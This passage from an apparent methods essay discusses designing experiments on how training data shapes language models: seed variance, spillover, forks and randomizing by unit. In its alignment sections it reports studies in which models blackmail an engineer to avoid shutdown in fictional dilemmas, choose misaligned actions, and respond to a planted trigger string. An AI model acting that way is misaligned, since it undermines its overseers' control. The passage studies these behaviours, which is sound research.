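Trials at several schools or clinics involve the same trade-off. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) treats the number of people per site and the number of sites as separate design decisions. A training run is like one site, and a trial at one site can't show how much the effect varies between sites. Two runs hardly help, because a 95% confidence interval based on two results extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.8 for five runs.

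Each run gives only one value for a whole-model property such as gender bias. The test questions then take the place of the documents, but a longer test can't make up for having only one run.

### How much runs differ by seed alone

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The table compares the variation between seeds with the sampling error from the limited number of questions. Both are in percentage points, averaged over checkpoints.

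| Test | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

The seed mattered less than the choice of questions on these tests, but this isn't always true. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between fine-tuning runs about twice as much as expected from the test's sampling error of 3.4 points. An experimenter therefore has to measure the variation between runs separately.

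Choosing a different outcome measure can reduce the noise. When Madaan and colleagues scored ARC-Challenge by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers, the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation across seeds rose from 46 to 382.

Their runs all shared a data order. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both the initial weights and the composition of the batches in *PolyPythias*. They added 45 runs to five existing Pythia models, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights.

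Training was mostly stable. At a given size, the models usually reached similar accuracy and went through the same phases at about the same steps. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model (410 million weights), whose loss spiked and whose accuracy dropped sharply. Of the 45 pairs of runs at that size, 16 combine a stable run with an unstable one. An experimenter who used such a pair as treatment and control could easily have blamed the treatment for the difference in accuracy.

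Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models with different seeds chose the same option, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. A finding about which questions a model gets right is therefore less likely to hold for another seed than a finding about its overall score.

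Gender-bias scores varied widely between runs, which Van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports similar variation among models fine-tuned on the same data with three seeds. Some measures of cognitive bias were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Whatever the cause, a bias score from one run is weak evidence about bias in another.

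### Swapping pronouns in 25 models

Sellam and colleagues repeated a pronoun experiment across the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT trained from different seeds for two million steps each. They trained every copy for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, then trained a small system on top of each model to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Their bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the system's gender associations and US employment statistics.

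Before the extra training, scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. Some of that variation came from training the small system, so Sellam and colleagues trained it 25 times for each of five models. The models with seeds 0 and 1 still averaged 0.368 and 0.571, a gap of 0.203 without any treatment.

The extra training lowered the average over all 25 models from 0.423 to 0.261. This drop of 0.162 was smaller than the gap between those two untreated models, but it was still clear (p = 0.001) because Sellam and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version and the score fell for most seeds. The comparison has the usual weakness of a before-and-after design, since the untreated models did not receive 50,000 more steps of ordinary text.

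The p-value comes from the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that accounts for the limited numbers of both seeds and test items.

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw test items in the same way.
3. Compute the difference between treated and untreated models on the drawn seeds and items.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the error, and the share with the wrong sign is the p-value.

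Their proof shows that, for large samples, the error variance has the same structure as the formula above, with one term that shrinks with more seeds and another that shrinks with more test items.

A second comparison shows why it matters to account for variation across both seeds and occupations. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models on text with swapped pronouns from the beginning. Their average bias score was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that received the swapped text only at the end. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, but resampling both gave p = 0.132. Even with 50 models, the evidence that swapping pronouns throughout training works better is therefore weak.

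### The seed variation that a fork shares

A fork starts from its parent's weights, so it inherits the initial weights, every earlier batch and any instability that the parent suffered. If the experimenter keeps the data order, it shares the later batches too, apart from the edits. Write the outcome of run r as

without treatment: m + uᵣ
with treatment: m + uᵣ + τ + vᵣ,

where m is the average untreated outcome, uᵣ is a quirk that the run has in either case, and vᵣ is the amount by which the treatment's effect in this run differs from the average. Subtracting the parent from the fork removes uᵣ and leaves τ + vᵣ. A control run with another seed, s, would leave τ + vᵣ + uᵣ − uₛ.

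Across the MultiBERTs, the average bias score per seed had a standard deviation of 0.11. If treated models varied as much, the difference between one treated and one untreated model with unrelated seeds would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, as large as the effect of swapping pronouns. In roughly one in seven such comparisons, swapping pronouns would appear to make the bias worse.

Sharing a seed helps even when the treatment begins early. Speck and Shepard changed one row at step 200 and found that their seed-matched pairs stayed far closer in function than models with different seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used matched seeds to test whether training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text improves a model. Across three seeds, the untreated model's average score varied by 0.5 points, while the gain from the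 bracket training was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

Matching does not remove vᵣ, whose size depends on the outcome being measured. In the same experiment, the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, so anyone who had trained only one pair could have reported either harm or benefit.

Repeating a fork from one checkpoint doesn't show how much results vary between separate runs, because all the repeats share the parent's early history. Gao and colleagues, who ran each of their experiments once, estimated the noise by repeating the last 10% of an ordinary run on three separate sets of data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. These scores suggest that the choice of late data adds little noise, but the three branches had the same initial weights and the same first 90% of training, so the check could not detect variation caused by the initial weights. *Physics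 of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, varied substantially even when only the initial weights changed.

The Pythia pronoun forks have the same limit, with only one parent at each size.

### Whether the next run matters

Developers train their largest models once, and people use that one set of weights. A publisher who wants to know whether a released model memorized its articles needs a precise estimate from the run that produced that model, as does a safety team deciding whether to release a model. An average over seeds would also cover other possible runs, which are irrelevant to both decisions.

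Most experiments on training data are meant to guide decisions about later models. A developer who tests a data source wants to know whether to use it again. The next model will have a new seed, and usually a different size and data mixture, so the finding has to hold across all of these changes and not only across seeds. A result that fails in the next model is useless for this decision, however small its standard error.

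The usual compromise is to measure the variation between runs on small models and assume that it applies to large ones. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares two ways of cleaning web text, did this with five seeds for each method at 400 million weights. The combined benchmark scores averaged 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of just under 0.004. At that noise level, a single pair of runs would rank the methods wrongly about once in a hundred tries, so single runs at larger sizes look defensible for an effect this big.

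The evidence is mixed on whether such estimates apply to other runs. Madaan and colleagues found that the variation between their 7-billion-weight models stayed roughly constant as the models improved, which suggests it would also stay constant with longer training. In PolyPythias, however, both failed runs were at the largest of the five sizes, so measuring the noise at 160 million weights would have given no warning of them.

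## Which model properties one run can identify

Repeating a run with new seeds makes an estimate less noisy, but it can't add an untreated comparison if the design lacks one. An experimenter can check three conditions before relying on a single run.

1. Each treated unit has an outcome of its own.
2. Untreated units have outcomes of the same kind, and chance decided which units received the treatment.
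3. Treating some units barely changes the outcomes of the others, or someone has measured how much it does.

When the first two hold, the difference between the groups estimates the direct effect. To learn what a control run would show, the experimenter also needs to know the spillover. In the linear example with b and c, the comparison within the run recovers this share of the total effect:

b / (b + c).

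If the spillover c is a tenth of the direct effect b, the comparison gives 91% of the total effect. If the two are equal, it gives half. If c is a third as large as b and has the opposite sign, it gives one and a half times the total effect.

| Property | Unit to randomize | Likely spillover | What one run can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization of a text | Document or random string | Small for random strings, larger for related prose | Nearly the total effect for random strings, the direct effect for prose |
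| Knowledge of an invented fact | Fact | Small if the facts share no pattern | Nearly the total effect |
| Behaviour tied to a marker | Marker | Depends on how well the model separates markers | Nearly the total effect, if the separation holds |
| A narrow skill | Whole skill | Large within a skill, unknown between skills | An average over many skills |
| Gender bias | Profession | Unknown | The direct effect on each profession's stereotype |
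| General capability | None | – | No effect estimate |
| Dispositions such as honesty | Topic or situation | Anywhere from almost none to almost all of the effect | The direct effect, which may be a small part of the total |

Invented facts are convenient because a model can only guess at a fact that its training data didn't contain. At the end of Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared run, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about their fictional facts. They had the public model as a baseline, but they could have measured the rate of correct guesses within the run by randomly holding out some of the facts.

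The same run tested behaviour tied to a marker by including a trigger string, which made the model repeat significantly more of its prompt. One trigger is only one treated unit. An experimenter who drew ten triggers from a list of twenty could compare them with the ten unused strings.

The effect of training on a narrow skill is harder to measure, because practice on some problems also helps with held-out ones, as it did for arithmetic in that run. The experimenter could invent twenty puzzles with unrelated rules, teach the model ten chosen at random, and test it on all twenty. This would show how much training on a puzzle helps the model solve it, on average, but not how much arithmetic training helps with arithmetic.

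General capability has no such substitute. *Alignment Pretraining* reports an average of 49% on seven ability tests for a baseline model and 45% for a model whose pretraining data included extra text about well-behaved AI. Without the baseline, readers could not infer anything about the text's effect from the 45%. The four-point difference is hard to interpret even with the baseline, because the second model also trained on its data in a different order and the researchers had the resources for only one seed.

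### Randomizing by profession

Swapping pronouns in a random half of the documents yields only one gender-bias score for the whole model, with no control score to compare it to. Randomizing by profession makes a comparison possible. An experimenter could list 40 professions, pick 20 at random, and swap pronouns only in passages about people in those 20. Each profession has its own stereotype score, such as how much more probability the model assigns to "doctor" after "He is a" than after "She is a", so the other 20 professions can serve as controls.

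With only 20 professions in each group, the estimate is fairly noisy. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16. When the edits begin partway through the run, the experimenter can subtract each profession's score at the last checkpoint before the edits from its later score. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.9, this reduces the standard error to 0.07.

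Nadkarni and colleagues came close to this design when they edited documents about particular professions. However, they chose professions for which the model already showed a bias, and compared the result with repeats of the original branch. In their experiment on facts, they also tested the facts they had not targeted, but they reported no similar test of untargeted professions.

Editing pronouns throughout a document, as in that experiment, also exposes the control group to the treatment. An article about a hospital might mention a control profession and three others. If the experimenter treats 20 of 40 professions, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of those three is treated, which would put the control profession in edited text. Editing only the pronouns that refer to a treated profession would avoid this, but the software would have to identify who each pronoun refers to.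 Professions that often appear together could also share one coin flip, as in the cluster designs.

The test can also mix treated and untreated professions, because each WinoBias sentence mentions two. If all pairs were equally common, both professions would be treated in 24% of sentences and neither in another 24%. In the remaining 51%, the model chooses between a treated profession and an untreated one, so its answer reflects both. The experimenter should compare only the unmixed sentences, or use a test that asks about one profession at a time.

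Even a perfect version of this design would miss any effect the edits have on all professions equally. Training on more text about women at work might weaken the model's association between men and work in general, including for the 20 untouched professions. The design also leaves out stereotypes unrelated to jobs. It measures how much the text about a profession shapes the stereotype of that profession, which is only part of how training text contributes to a model's gender bias.

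### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

A disposition, such as honesty, is a tendency that appears across many situations. An experimenter could treat a random half of those situations, for example by adding stories in which an AI admits its mistakes at work but none in which it does so in a game. Whether this is useful depends on how far the training carries over to the untreated half.

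In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, training on narrow data such as insecure code also changes the model's behaviour in unrelated conversations. Anyone who used those conversations as the untreated group would mistake the changed behaviour for the model's normal behaviour and underestimate the effect of the training.

A possible reason is that narrow fine-tuning makes one general change to the model, which then affects its behavior on both training and test prompts. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the shifts in a model's internal activations after narrow fine-tuning overlapped moderately to strongly between the training prompts and the test prompts. They also varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, but no schedule clearly produced a model that fitted the data as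 well and behaved better elsewhere.

The misalignment varied across test questions, so the estimated spillover depends on which questions the experimenter asks. In an extreme case from Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary questions brought out almost none of the misbehaviour that a code template did.

### Alignment training that stays narrow

The effects of training a model to behave well can spread just as unevenly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned separate copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma.

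| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas lowered the score on this test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on the conversations in which the AI only advises a person facing a dilemma did improve the audit results. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

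Lindsey (2026) similarly writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in particular contexts.

Without an untreated copy of the model, an experimenter studying these datasets could have used situations absent from the training data as the comparison. Training on the similar dilemmas hardly affected the audits, so the audits would have been a reasonable choice for that dataset. For the advice conversations, the fictional dilemmas would have seemed a natural choice, but the comparison would have missed a drop of about 21 points on them. Both datasets were meant to train the same disposition, so knowing the disposition is not enough to predict how much the training will affect other situations. The experimenter has to measure this spillover for each dataset.

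A disposition can also depend on the identity the model adopts. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name works a little like a control token, but safety training may also have changed the model's behaviour under other names, so that behaviour is not an untreated baseline.

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, which takes so little compute that researchers can usually train a separate control. Using a single run would save far more compute in pretraining, but spillover might be different there.

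### Texts about AI in the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* gives the most direct evidence on pretraining. The researchers had a language model write 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action and a similar number in which it chooses the misaligned one. They generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks.

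They then compared four separate models. The baseline used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed text about AI, which meant replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, aligned for one model and misaligned for the other. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
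|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents lowered the rate by 36 points on the article questions, which they were written for, and by 34 points on the textbook questions. In a single run, the textbook questions would have been the untreated group. If both groups had started at the same rate and changed by these amounts, they would have differed by two points, about a twentieth of the effect on the article questions. Comparing the actual rates, 9% on the article questions and 6% on the textbook questions, would even make the documents look slightly harmful, because the article questions started with a higher rate. Random assignment would remove that imbalance on average, but not the spillover to untreated questions.

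The misaligned documents had the opposite pattern, raising the rate by six points on the article questions and leaving it unchanged on the textbook questions. A comparison within one run would therefore have found the whole six points. This result is less certain than the other because the difference is much smaller and each model had only one seed. The study's error bars reflect different wordings of the prompt, not different runs.

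Removing text about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions. The filter targeted the whole subject, so no group of questions was untreated, and measuring the effect required a second model. An experimenter could instead choose a random half of the subtopics, such as deception or the pursuit of power, and remove only text about those, but discussions of AI risk often cover several subtopics at once.

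Spillover between the question sets may have been large partly because both use the same format and cover similar risks. For the same reason, the textbook questions don't show whether the model would behave better in, say, a long task with real tools. The researchers also found that the aligned documents did not protect a model from emergent misalignment during later fine-tuning.

After post-training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline chose misaligned actions on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned documents. The model trained with misaligned documents did worse than the baseline before post-training but better afterwards. A single run measured at only one of these stages could therefore mislead readers about the other, even with a perfect comparison group.

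Other pretraining studies of safety also relied on separate models. Sam and colleagues varied when safety data entered the training mix, and a single run can start adding that data at only one point. Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded. A single run could have treated some types of harm and not others, but their result would be hard to recover from that comparison if learning to refuse one type also helped the model refuse the rest.

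### Adding a fork

When one run isn't enough, a fork from a checkpoint can often supply the missing comparison with much less compute than a second full run. *Alignment Pretraining* also tried adding synthetic documents only during midtraining, starting from the baseline's checkpoint. Midtraining was the last 9% of the tokens, so a fork of this kind would take roughly 1,800 of the 20,000 GPU-hours needed for a whole run.

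An even shorter run trained the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents. After post-training, the model given aligned documents this way chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model that had trained on such documents throughout. For a developer who wants a better-behaved model, the short run is a good substitute for training on the documents throughout. It is a flawed estimate of the documents' effect, though, because the baseline did not receive the extra billion tokens. Training the baseline on a billion more ordinary tokens would separate the effect of the documents from the effect of more training.

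A late fork still can't show what effect the same documents would have earlier in training. In models that had not yet been post-trained, adding the documents late changed the models' choices more than adding them throughout training, even though the late versions used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

Randomizing units inside the fork gives more information with the same compute. Suppose the original branch has an average stereotype score of 1.0. In the fork, the experimenter edits text about a random half of the professions, and the average scores end at 0.5 for the treated professions and 0.8 for the untreated ones. The estimated effect within the fork is −0.3, but the untreated professions also score 0.2 lower than in the original branch. If this spillover grows in proportion to the treated share, treating every profession would lower the average by 0.7.

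Part of the 0.2 could be noise, which the experimenter can measure by running the unedited branch again. Another branch with every profession treated would test the estimate of 0.7. The experimenter can therefore use forks to measure spillover at full scale, but only for a treatment applied late in the run.

### Adding small runs

Small control runs cover the part of training that a late fork leaves out. The experimenter trains several small models with the treatment applied to a random half of the units, several with it applied to all of them, and several without it. Comparing these models shows what share of the total effect the within-run comparison recovers, and how much that share varies between seeds. The experimenter can then use the share to correct the comparison in the large run.

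For example, if the comparison recovers 40% of the total effect in the small models and gives −0.2 in the large one, the corrected estimate is −0.5. Training five small models in each of the three groups would take 11,850 GPU-hours, at the 790 GPU-hours quoted earlier for a 1.7-billion-weight model. That is less than one run of the larger models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

The correction assumes that spillover makes up the same share of the effect in large models as in small ones. This is doubtful for dispositions, since a more capable model may draw broader lessons from the same text. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, although they saw improvements in every production model they applied them to. Measuring the share at two or three model sizes could show whether it changes with scale.

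With small runs, experimenters can also randomize treatments across whole models, which is the only way to get a randomized estimate of an effect on a property such as general capability. Eight runs can test seven treatments at once if each treatment is present in four runs and absent from the other four, and every pair of treatments occurs together in exactly two runs. The effect of each treatment is then the difference between two averages of four runs. Testing the seven separately with the same precision would take 32 runs, four for each treatment and four shared controls. The eight-run design relies on the treatments not changing one another's effects, which is more plausible for chemistry papers and Python code than for two collections of stories about honest AI.

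If the budget allows one full control run, several experiments can share it, as they shared the public model in the study by Bordt and Pawelczyk. Putting ten experiments in one treated run takes two runs including the control, whereas giving each its own treated run would take eleven. This works for outcomes that only one of the experiments is likely to affect. If two might both change the model's honesty, comparing the treated run with the control shows only their combined effect, and separating them takes another run or a fork that leaves one out.
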